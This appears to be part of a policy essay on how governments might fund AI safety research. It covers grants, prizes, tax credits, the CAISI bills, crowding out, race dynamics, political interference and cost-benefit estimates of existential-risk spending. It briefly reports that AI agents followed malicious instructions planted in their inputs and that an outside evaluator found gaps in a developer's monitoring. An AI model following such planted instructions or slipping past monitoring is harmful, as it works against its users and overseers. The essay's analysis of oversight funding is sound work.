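A grant provides money in advance, so the funder carries the risk. That suits exploratory research, where nobody can describe the result beforehand. Britain's main example is AISI's Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with £15 million and offers grants of up to £1 million, plus computing time. In February 2026 the government said the fund had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and would support about 60 projects in eight countries. Company contributions to a publicly run fund are a voluntary version of the research levy,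 with the drawback that companies can stop contributing.

The American counterpart is AI Forge, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, runs with the National Science Foundation and CAISI. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) justifies the programme by noting that many problems that matter for national security get little attention because they "lack immediate commercial applications". The research covers interpretability, control of AI systems and resistance to attack. Universities would lead projects lasting up to a year and worth $750,000 to $3 million or more, according to the programme manager's letter in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (Marge, 2026). Eight frontier developers and more than fifteen senior AI officials from the armed forces and intelligence agencies helped choose the problems.

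A forum of companies, universities and officials, administered by a non-profit, is to select and manage the projects. DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities what they could offer, and funding one project for each at the minimum amount would cost almost $100 million. The research is about safety, but it is for the military, and a year is short for the exploratory work that Trout thinks companies neglect. The frontier developers also help steer the research, which makes the results more likely to be used and less likely to embarrass the developers.

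A prize pays only for success, so the contestants carry the risk. A team with a one-in-ten chance of winning $2 million should spend no more than $200,000 on the attempt, unless it has other reasons to do the work. Prizes therefore favour teams that already have money. They also need a goal clear enough for judges to tell when a team has met it.

The U.S. Senate's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Maggie Hassan and Jim Banks introduced as S. 3336, would have the Department of Homeland Security hold at least two competitions. One would reward models that resist attack in some high-risk use. It comes close to having a clear test for winning, since the judges can attack the entries. The other would reward interpretability. The bill asks its judges to consider how far an entry "advances broadly applicable principles", which is more like choosing between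 grant applications. The bill would authorise $10 million in total for fiscal years 2026 to 2030, or $2 million a year. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls it a first step. AIP, a physics organisation that tracks science bills, lists no action on it since its introduction in December 2025 (*Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025*, 2025).

Other prize money proposed in Congress has little to do with safety. *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Booker, 2026) describes National Science Foundation prizes of at least $1 million for using AI to solve hard problems. Supporters of safety research should not count these prizes as safety funding.

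A tax credit lets the company choose the work. In the worked example, a 20% credit on safety spending would raise the developer's spending from $69 million to $92 million and cost taxpayers about $18 million. An 80% credit would raise it to the ideal $230 million and cost taxpayers $184 million. That is cheaper than buying all the work outright, because the credit applies to each extra dollar the company spends. But if the developer passes off $1 billion of ordinary product work as safety research, a 20% credit costs another $200 million and buys no extra safety research. A start-up with no profits gets no benefit unless the government pays the credit in cash. Trout cites a proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation for such tax incentives, limited to AI security, which is easier to define than safety.

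In a purchase commitment, a government promises to buy a product that does not yet exist. In 2009, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion towards pneumonia vaccines that met a written specification. A similar commitment to buy a reliable lie detector for AI models would need a specification that nobody can write yet. With a flawed specification, a company could collect the money for a worthless product, much as a program that always answers "unsafe" beat five real models on the R-Judge benchmark. Purchase commitments are better suited to narrower products, such as hardened software for a power grid.

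Free computing time suits researchers who lack computers of their own. The National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, gives academics access to computing power and data. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee voted 29–0 in June 2026 for a bill to write the resource into law. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, spoke of helping researchers develop "safe and trustworthy AI", but researchers in most fields of AI can use the resource, so it counts as general research funding. Computing time also can't give academics access to the internals of models that developers keep private.

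### The bills that would authorise CAISI

Grants and prizes end, but a testing institute needs money every year. In the United States, an authorising law defines an agency's job and suggests a budget, and a yearly appropriation then releases the money. CAISI has had appropriations but no authorising law, and four proposals in 2026 would give it one.

Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act passed the same committee unanimously. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call reports that Obernolte called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than the bill provided (*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*).

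The most generous proposal is a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte worked on with Trahan, a Democrat. *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Rep. Trahan's office, sets out $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. CAISI could also collect fees from large frontier developers and from the private bodies it would license to check them, and could pay experts more than the normal federal scale. The draft would combine public money with fees like those that support the nuclear regulator.

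The other two proposals keep the centre weaker. The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), from Representative Ted Lieu, would authorise $10 million for fiscal 2027 and close the centre after six years. It would also bar government bodies from regulating a company on the basis of information that company gave the centre. That might make companies more candid, but it would also make the centre's evaluations less useful to the government. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, would limit the centre to voluntary work and give it no new enforcement powers.

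None of these had become law by late November. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported on 24 November that House Republicans hoped to pass the $100 million version before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) judges that the shape of their AI policy is still unclear.

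| Programme or bill | Form | Sum | Status | Safety money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (UK) | Grants and computing time | £27m in all | Running | Yes |
| AI Forge (US) | University projects | $750,000 to $3m or more each | Preparing to invite proposals | Yes, for national security |
| Reliable AI Research Act | Prizes | $10m over five years | Introduced | Yes |
| AI Grand Challenges Act | Prizes | At least $1m each | Proposed | No, general AI |
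| National AI Research Resource bill | Computing time and data | Not fixed here | Through House committee | No, general AI |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Institute (CAISI) | $20m a year, 2027–2032 | Through House committee | Mostly |
| Great American AI Act | Institute (CAISI), part fees | $100m a year, 2027–2029 | Discussion draft | Mostly |
| American Leadership in AI Act | Institute (CAISI) | $10m for 2027 | Introduced | Mostly, for the CAISI part |

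### Matching remedies to causes

A government could use several of these remedies at once, since the causes of underspending occur together. The table pairs each cause with the remedy that addresses it most directly.

| Cause of underspending | Remedy that fits | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm falls on strangers, and the developer could afford to pay | Strict liability | Developer | Victims must trace the harm to its source |
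| The harm would bankrupt the developer | Compulsory insurance with inspections, or a direct safety rule | Developer | Nobody may sell enough cover |
| Rivals punish any developer that slows down | A minimum standard or spending share that binds them all | Developers | Relabelling, and rivals abroad |
| Rivals can use the research for free, and it bears on today's products | A joint research body with a compulsory levy | Developers | Members may avoid awkward questions |
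| Research is exploratory, with no product in sight | Grants, with computing time where machines are scarce | Taxpayers or donors | Officials must pick projects |
| Volunteers maintain software that everyone needs | Long-term pay for maintainers | Taxpayers and large users | Owners may not install the fixes |
| Government cannot judge the developers' claims | A permanent public evaluator | Taxpayers, or fees fixed in law | Few payers, with leverage over access |
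| Other countries share the benefit | A fund in which each country pays only if the others do | Taxpayers of many countries | Governments may not agree on shares |

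## What can go wrong when governments fund AI safety?

Public funding can fail in practice even when it suits the cause of the problem. It can replace private money, raise researchers' pay without producing much more research, or make it cheaper for developers to race. Both politicians and the companies being tested can interfere with publicly funded institutions. Demsetz's advice applies to all of these failures, so we should ask how likely each one is and whether another arrangement would do better.

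### Does public money replace private money?

In the worked example, a developer that would have spent $69 million on safety anyway let the government pay instead, and safety did not improve. Economists call this crowding out. Nobody seems to have measured it for AI safety, so the evidence has to come from other fields.

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) studied the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research. Comparing well-funded and poorly funded areas would mislead, because the NIH may send money where breakthroughs are already likely. The study avoided this problem by using a quirk in the NIH's rules. About 180 committees score applications in their own scientific fields. Each of the NIH's institutes, most of which cover a disease or a part of the body, then funds its applications in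 order of score until its money runs out.

An application that just misses the cut-off is about as good as one that just makes it. For each combination of disease, scientific field and year, the researchers looked at applications within 25 places of the cut-off and assumed that half of them would normally succeed. If a combination had ten such applications and seven were funded, they counted the two extra grants as a windfall. They then checked whether combinations with larger windfalls later produced more company patents.

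An extra $10 million of NIH money led to about 2.7 more private-sector patents in related areas, including patents that did not cite the NIH-funded research. If grants had fully replaced the companies' own research, the figure would have been zero. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from roughly zero to 5.3. An earlier study valued a drug-industry patent at $11.2 million, which would make 2.7 patents worth about $30 million. Azoulay and colleagues think this is probably an upper bound. About half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for.

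This is good evidence that public money increased what companies produced, but it doesn't show that they kept up their own spending. Patents can rise while private budgets fall if, for example, companies hire NIH-trained scientists. The benefits were also slow. Within ten years, only about 20% of grants from the early 1980s had led to research that a patent cited.

*The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) looked directly at companies' research spending, using data on industries in many rich countries and on individual French firms. Governments often raise defence research spending for military reasons that have little to do with an industry's commercial prospects, so the paper used those changes to isolate the effect of public money. A 10% rise in government-funded research led to a rise of about 5% in private research, the opposite of crowding out.

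Neither result carries over easily to AI safety. In 2008 the NIH paid for 28% of American medical research and companies for 59%, whereas CAISI's budget is tiny compared with Anthropic's. Taken literally, the defence result would mean that doubling a tiny federal safety budget makes companies raise theirs by about 40%, which is implausible. A small budget cannot displace much private money, but it can still be wasted entirely if it pays for work that companies already do. Grants for better instruction-following would probably be wasted in this way, while grants for studying failures that harm only third parties would displace little private spending.

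Public funding for AI safety may be more likely to displace donations than company spending. The economists James Andreoni and Abigail Payne studied more than 8,000 American charities and estimated in 2011 that a government grant reduced private giving by about 75% of the grant's value, almost entirely because the charities then did less fundraising. If that held for AI safety groups, a £10 million grant would add only about £2.5 million to their budgets. But these groups get most of their money from a few large foundations that watch the field closely. If the government funds one project, a foundation can move its money to another, so the field as a whole need not lose private funding.

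### Too few people to hire

Much of a research budget goes on salaries, and the number of qualified researchers can't grow quickly. The economist Austan Goolsbee showed in 1998 that federal research spending had raised the pay of American scientists and engineers, especially in fields close to defence such as physics and aeronautics. He calculated that the usual estimates of the spending's benefits were 30–50% too high. Companies without federal money had to match the higher pay, so they could afford less research.

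As an invented example, suppose that a 10% rise in pay attracts about 5% more people to AI safety research, and that the money for hiring them doubles. Pay then rises by 59% and the number of researchers by only 26%. If the field has years to train people, so that a 10% rise in pay attracts about 20% more of them, pay rises by 26% and the number of researchers by 59%.

Governments are also in a weak position to compete for staff. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who would run its work on catastrophic risks, at $555,000 a year plus shares. AISI's advertisements that year offered technical staff up to £145,000, or about $193,000, and the ordinary American federal pay scale stopped at $195,200. The OpenAI job is more senior than a typical government post, but company shares alone can be worth more than a civil servant's salary. Donors, whose giving may triple in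 2026, also compete for many of the same people.

Somewhat reassuringly, Moretti and colleagues found that the extra private research spending in their data reflected more research jobs and not just better pay. Higher pay also moves money from taxpayers to researchers, so the country loses mainly through the effects of the tax. Better pay in safety work may attract people who would otherwise make models more capable, which is partly the point of funding it. Nearly 130 responses to DARPA's call to universities suggest that capable teams exist outside the companies, although answering a call is much easier than doing the research.

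Governments can also spend some of the money on computing instead of researchers. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) point out in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* that developers can respond more easily to a change in the price of computing than to a change in researchers' wages, because machines are easier to accumulate. A grant of computing time becomes more valuable relative to a salary as AI agents become able to do more of the experimental work.

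A shortage of researchers is a reason to raise spending steadily and pay for training early rather than spend nothing, since their number will not grow if nobody offers to pay them.

### When help makes the race faster

A driver with better brakes may drive faster, and a developer that finds safety easier may put the saving into capability. Jensen and colleagues built a model in which developers compete for a single prize. Each buys computing power at a price r and divides it between performance (Xₚ) and safety (Xₛ), according to two formulas:

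p = B × Xₚ^β

s = A × Xₛ^α ÷ p^θ

Here p is the system's performance, and s is the odds that its developer avoids causing a disaster. An s of 9 means nine-to-one odds, or a 10% chance of disaster. A and B are the developer's productivity at safety and performance, while α and β measure how much extra computing helps with each. When θ is above zero, a more capable system is harder to make safe. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's total performance. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every developer suffers a loss.

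When computing becomes cheaper, developers buy more of it for both purposes. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles both purchases. If θ is 0.5, s rises by 19% and a 10% risk falls to 8.5%. If θ is 1.5, s falls by 16% and the risk rises to 11.7%. The threshold is θ = α/β, which is 1 here. Above it, a government that wants fewer disasters should make computing more expensive. Jensen and colleagues found the same threshold when they allowed developers to change how they divide their computing. Their results come from solving the model numerically for many sets of values, which is weaker than a proof.

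The results are more surprising when only one developer gets the cheaper computing.

| Who gets cheaper computing | What happens to safety in the model |
|---|---|
| One of two similar developers, with a small subsidy | It falls, unless θ is low |
| One developer, with an enormous subsidy | It becomes almost perfect, because rivals can't compete and the leader can afford to be careful |
| The more productive of two developers, with a moderate subsidy | It improves when θ is middling, but no subsidy at all is best when θ is high |
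| The developer that thinks safety is much harder than its rival does | It does better than if the rival got the subsidy, provided only the winner can cause a disaster |
| The developer that thinks safety is only slightly harder | It often falls |

The enormous subsidy works only if the developer cares only about winning. A developer that also values capability for its own sake would keep increasing it after its rivals had dropped out. The government would also have to choose a national champion and give it the market, which creates the dependence that worries Fox.

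Helping the developer that fears a disaster more can also backfire, because its rival cuts corners on safety to keep up and the fearful developer may be unable to compensate. In many versions of the model, it is better to subsidise the less fearful developer. A comfortable lead gives that developer less reason to rush, and its more cautious competitor won't sacrifice much safety to catch up.

The analysis so far covers computing that developers can use for anything. Most supporters of public funding want to pay for safety research, which would raise A for everyone, and the same equations cover that case. Suppose there are two identical developers, α and β are 0.5, θ is 1, and each developer would lose as much from a disaster as the prize is worth. Each has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, so the chance of at least one is 19%. Public research then doubles A.

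If neither developer changed its behaviour, the chance of a disaster would fall to about 10%. But each now does best by spending 23% less on safety and 51% more on performance, so the chance falls only to about 14%, and the race cancels roughly two-fifths of the benefit. Research that also makes models more capable would raise B and cancel more. In this version, the race never cancels the whole benefit if the developers are identical, safety spending has diminishing returns, and the chance that any one developer causes a disaster is below 50%.

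That is more encouraging than the RAND game between two countries, in which making racing safer could lead two careful rivals to race and leave both worse off. The results differ because the countries could choose between only two speeds, whereas these developers can speed up a little. Real developers probably make both kinds of choice. They adjust their budgets gradually, but releasing a model early is closer to a yes-or-no decision.

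So the race lowers the return on safety research without eliminating it, and the race is a strong objection to giving frontier developers cheap computing with no conditions. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which developers promise a certain level of safety in return for the discount. Such a contract needs an evaluator who can check the promise and is free to report the findings.

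### What happened to CAISI

The American government's AI evaluator has had three names in four years. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from the name the Biden administration had given it. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and the centre's name changed again that autumn.

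Changes of leadership did more damage. In April 2026 a former Anthropic researcher took over the centre, and within days the White House asked the researcher to resign. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal article. By early May the centre had a new director, Chris Fall, who said that "independent, rigorous" measurement was essential to understanding frontier AI (Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026)). Fall left after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director, the Associated Press reports.

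In May the White House also made the centre delete an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented a new executive order on testing. The centre kept testing models for other agencies, but a national-security memo from the same period named security officials in its section on AI threats and left the centre out.

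The reports were informative before they stopped. In 2025, for example, the centre found that AI agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them. That finding suited an administration that wants American AI to lead. There is no such evidence about how the administration would have treated a damaging report on an American model, and there were no reports for half of 2026.

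In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders report to the president and the White House chief of staff (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). A week later, the press reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Kratsios, whom Lutnick had invited to help manage the centre six months earlier. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). By November, former officials were telling the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

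The administration was also secretive about its testing rules. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to hand over key ones (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

There are arguments for both withholding the reports and the reported move. Some test results would help attackers, but that danger would justify cutting passages from a report more easily than withholding every report. The centre's defenders told the Associated Press that officials close to the president may get more attention and money for their work. But the administration had asked Congress to more than double the centre's budget before the reported move, so the centre did not need to be closer to the White House for the administration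 to seek more money for it.

Political interference is a serious objection because much of an evaluator's value comes from publishing its findings. As an invented example, suppose an evaluator costs $30 million a year, and its findings are worth $10 million a year if only officials see them and $100 million if everyone does. The evaluator is worth its cost if it can publish in more than about 22% of years. Interference can therefore greatly reduce an evaluator's value before it stops being worth the cost, but on these figures a government that expects to silence its evaluator permanently should not pay for one.

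### Offices that are harder to silence

Some governments have protected other public bodies that produce findings ministers dislike. Britain's statistics authority answers directly to Parliament under a 2007 law, and in 2017 its statistical office stopped showing ministers its figures before publication. Another law passed in 2017 protects research grants by writing into law the Haldane principle, an older convention that ministers set broad budgets and experts judge individual proposals.

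American protections have held less well. The head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics serves a four-year term, but in August 2025 Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, hours after the bureau reported weak job growth. The National Science Foundation cancelled more than a thousand existing grants the same year, many on diversity or misinformation, although courts restored some. Spreading money among many research teams makes it harder for a government to silence them all at once, but the grant cancellations suggest it is still possible.

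The Bureau of Labor Statistics, however, kept publishing its monthly figures, apart from gaps during a government shutdown that autumn. It announces release dates long in advance, so people notice when a report is missing. CAISI had no such calendar, so its reports could stop in June without much public argument, and Congress took about two months to ask why.

A publication duty would be an easy improvement. A law could require a summary of every test within, for example, 60 days of a model's release, and let the director withhold dangerous passages only after explaining the omissions to a committee of legislators. A fixed term for the director would help less, since McEntarfer was dismissed despite having one. Britain also needs stronger safeguards. AISI belongs to a ministry, which renamed it in 2025, and it publishes freely because ministers currently want it to.

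### When the companies under test help to pay

Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab is an example of a different threat to independence. OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies are giving it up to £200 million in credits for their own models, twice the government's contribution (TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*).

Credits priced at £200 million cost the companies less than that, because running a model costs less than its price. If it costs 40% of the price, an invented figure, the companies spend £80 million and gain an important customer whose staff and software will adapt to their products. The lab also gains, because buying the same computing at full price would triple the cost to taxpayers.

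The conflict of interest is indirect, because testing the companies' models is AISI's job, not the lab's. But a model that helps somebody make a pathogen is an obvious biological threat. A minister who has just thanked two companies for £200 million may be slower to announce that one of their models can do this, and the lab's own scientists may hesitate to investigate.

Evidence from medicine suggests that these worries are reasonable. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed comparisons of drug and device studies for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. They found that manufacturer-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. Companies may sponsor their most promising products, which would explain part of the difference. The Gujarat experiment does not have this weakness, and auditors there who depended on the plants misreported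 the plants' pollution on a large scale.

OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project, though a much smaller sum, raises a more direct conflict of interest. It is about a fifth of a fund for research on keeping AI under human control, and some of that research could show that OpenAI's methods do not work. OpenAI has also lobbied for CAISI. In June 2026 it called for the centre to get more resources and responsibilities, and Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, praised the centre's testing and its relationships with leading companies.

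Sceptics can explain OpenAI's request for more testing as a preference for a tester it knows over security officials who might hold up its releases, while supporters can take it as a sign that the company does not fear honest tests. Both explanations fit the facts. In 2026 the White House stopped the reports, while at least one of the tested companies argued for strengthening the centre. Political and industry pressure can also combine. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften the centre's findings to please the industry.

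Governments can limit the influence that comes with company contributions by publishing the terms, refusing donors any say over what the lab publishes, and keeping credits away from the staff who test the donors' models. They can also avoid depending on a single donor. If two companies each supplied half of the £200 million, losing one would leave the lab with two-thirds of its resources, provided its software worked with the other company's models. Cash in a common fund would be better still, though companies will give it less readily than credits.

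### Which objections should stop the spending?

Two uses of public money look like mistakes even when a government manages them well. One is paying a rich developer for safety work that its customers already reward, because the money only replaces what the developer would have spent itself. The other is giving frontier developers cheap computing that they can use for anything, which raises the risk under many of the conditions in Jensen and colleagues' model.

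Political control can defeat the case for funding a particular institution. Without a duty to publish, a larger budget for CAISI as it stood in November 2026 would mostly pay for reports to officials who had just shown that they preferred to keep them private. The testing would still have some value to those officials, who may use the reports well, but the public's need for independent information would not be a reason for the increase. The same money could fund a different evaluator with better protection from political control.

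The shortage of researchers and the risk of capture mainly affect how fast governments should spend and on what terms, but the remedies interfere with one another. Industry fees would protect an evaluator from yearly budget fights but make it financially dependent on the companies it tests. Many experts who came for the short "tours of duty" that Kratsios favours would soon want jobs at the companies they had tested. Tighter rules on moving to industry would reduce that conflict of interest but make the posts harder to fill.

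A government can make safety testing less vulnerable to its own interference by giving some of the testing money to outside evaluators, under multi-year contracts that guarantee the right to publish. METR, an outside evaluator, published its findings about gaps in OpenAI's monitoring in October 2026, four months after the White House had told CAISI to stop issuing reports.

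## How much public spending could be justified?

For roads, medicines and clean air, officials estimate how many deaths a measure would prevent, put a dollar value on each life saved and compare the total with the cost. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Stanford economist Jones (2025) applies this method to the chance that advanced AI kills everyone, and finds that spending at least 1% of American GDP a year would be worthwhile in most of the cases considered. That is about $290 billion, or 29,000 times CAISI's budget.

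### The opening sum

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and American agencies use figures of around $10 million when they evaluate safety rules.

Jones multiplies the value of a statistical life, about $10 million, by a 1% risk of death from AI. Avoiding that risk is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, that is $5,000 a year, or nearly 6% of income.

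For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that 4% was not necessarily the right amount.

This calculation applies the value of a statistical life to a risk much larger than those it was estimated from. Agencies derive that value mainly from the extra pay that people earn in slightly dangerous jobs, and a 1% risk is a hundred times larger than the 1-in-10,000 risk in the example. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid the small risk may not have $100,000 to avoid the large one. The $100,000 is also the value of removing the whole risk, which no known programme can do. Jones's model tries to address both problems.

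### The model

A typical person has income y, spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c = y − x. This goes on for one period, which lasts ten years in the main case. At the end of it there is a single chance, δ(x), that everyone dies. The person chooses x to make this as large as possible:

u(c) + β × (1 − δ(x)) × V

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming c now, V is the value of a person's future life if they survive, and β reduces that value because it comes later. Each extra dollar of consumption matters more as consumption falls, so people in the model never give up all consumption for safety.

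Spending lowers the risk along a curve. If z is total spending, measured in years of GDP, the curve is

δ = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^z]

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and ξ is the share of that removable part that one year's GDP would remove. In the main case δ₀ is 1% and both φ and ξ are a half. Spending a whole year's GDP therefore cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%, a second year's GDP cuts it to 0.625%, and no amount of money gets it below 0.5%.

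At the best level, the last dollar spent on safety is worth exactly as much as a dollar of consumption. Jones rearranges this condition into

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of income spent on safety, η is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more, and v is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of yearly consumption. Consumption per person is about $56,000, so v is about 180. With η at 0.01 and the risk at 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the best share is just under 1.8% of income. Jones regards these as cautious numbers, and solving the full model gives much larger ones.

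| Case | Best spending each year, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk starts at 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Twenty years to prepare | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive now | 29.5% | 0.56% |

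Only the last row gives weight to future generations. It assumes that each future life is worth twice the remaining life of an average American, who is about 40.

Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The starting risk ranged from 0% to 2%, φ from 0 to 1, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. When the model also counted future people, the average rose to 18.4% and the share of runs with no spending fell to 15%. With a starting risk of up to 10% and no weight on future people, the average was 20.7%.

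### A mismatch of units

These totals seem inconsistent with the paper's own estimate of the value of safety. In the main case, Jones values eliminating all the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP. Yet spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP, and it removes only two-thirds of that risk. Each person pays about $134,000 to lower their chance of death by a third of a percentage point, a reduction worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life.

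The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), gives a figure of at least 1% of GDP a year, but the model behind it seems to mix units. It measures income and spending in ten-year blocks but values a life at 180 single years of consumption, which is only 18 ten-year blocks. In the main case, this makes safety look ten times more valuable than it should. With consistent units, the first dollar spent returns about 42 cents and the best amount to spend is nothing. The March 2025 draft tabulates twelve cases, and after this correction only the one that counts future people justifies any spending, about 5% of GDP a year. The averages from the model's random runs have the same problem.

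Safety spending could still be worthwhile after the correction, because the answer depends mostly on ξ. In the main case, spending 1% of GDP removes only about 0.7% of the removable risk, at a cost of roughly $25 million per expected American life saved. If spending a year's GDP removed more than about 81% of the removable risk, instead of 50%, some spending would be worthwhile even without counting future people. Neither Jones nor anyone else has measured ξ. Research funding in general has the same gap. The Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda* says the field cannot answer basic questions about what research spending produces, how soon, and compared with what alternative.

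Even a correct version of the model would not give governments a research budget, because the spending it estimates covers anything that lowers the risk, including companies' own precautions, better security and slower releases. Most of the 4% of GDP that Jones counts for the pandemic was lost business, not public money. The model also takes the development of AI as given, so it cannot be used to compare safety spending with slowing AI down. It does not cover who should pay either. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research, but does not answer.

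### Working backwards from the cost

If nobody knows how effective the spending is, break-even analysis shows how effective it would have to be to justify its cost. A programme that costs C pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a loss L by at least C / L. For example, a $10 billion programme pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a $1 trillion loss by at least one percentage point.

| Size of the loss | How much $10 billion must lower its chance |
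|---|---|
| $100 billion | 10 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 1 point |
| $10 trillion | 0.1 point |
| $100 trillion | 0.01 point |

The one-point requirement rises to 1.2 points if raising each dollar of tax costs the economy $1.20, as in the earlier example of a government safety test. If the loss would also come ten years from now, the requirement rises to about 1.6 points when the government discounts the future at 3% a year, and to about 2.4 points at 7%.

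The result means little without the starting risk. Someone who thinks the chance of a $1 trillion AI accident is 0.5% can reject the programme, because even removing the whole risk would not repay its cost. Someone who puts the chance at 10% can support the programme if they believe it would remove about a tenth of the risk, a claim researchers can debate.

RAND has used the method to test whether a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI could be justified under a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to the summary in Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid, veiligheid* (2026). Even if such a programme broke even, public money might not have been needed, since customers already pay for some work on reliability.

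### A package that passes the ordinary test

In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) argue that some US spending to prevent catastrophes passes a cost-benefit test even with unfavourable numbers for value and timing. Thornley is a philosopher at Oxford, and Shulman was an adviser to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety now called Coefficient Giving.

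They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. Together these make about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, which is more than half of a world population below 9 billion. An average American's chance of dying in one during the next decade is then about 1%, the figure that Jones uses for AI alone.

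Shulman and Thornley then price a package of defences for ten years.

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| The Biden administration's pandemic preparedness plan, extended to ten years | $176bn |
| A network that checks waterways and wastewater for new pathogens | $122bn |
| More staff for the treaty against biological weapons | $0.8bn |
| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10bn |
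| AI safety research and governance | up to $10bn |

The total cost is about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. They assume the package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. They use the Department of Transportation's lowest value of a life, $7 million, and the government's highest discount rate, 7% a year. They also assume the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Even so, the benefit is $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today. With the department's main value of $11.8 million, a 3% rate and their best guess of a 0.5-point reduction, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

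This is a much more optimistic view of what spending can achieve than Jones's main case. Before discounting, the package costs about $2.2 million per expected American life saved, compared with $25 million on Jones's curve. Neither figure was measured. Shulman and Thornley defend theirs by asking readers to imagine a thousand versions of the world in 2025, and find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them.

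Break-even analysis lets the reader relax that assumption. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious values, the package pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by about 0.06 percentage points, or 1 in 1,600. The AI part, at $10 billion, would need to lower it by only about 1 in 65,000. If Ord's estimate of AI risk is right, that is less than a five-hundredth of the risk over the decade. But AI accounts for only 3% of the itemised cost, and Shulman and Thornley do not estimate its effect separately. The package could therefore break even because of its pandemic defences, even if the AI spending achieved nothing.

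### Where the ordinary test stops

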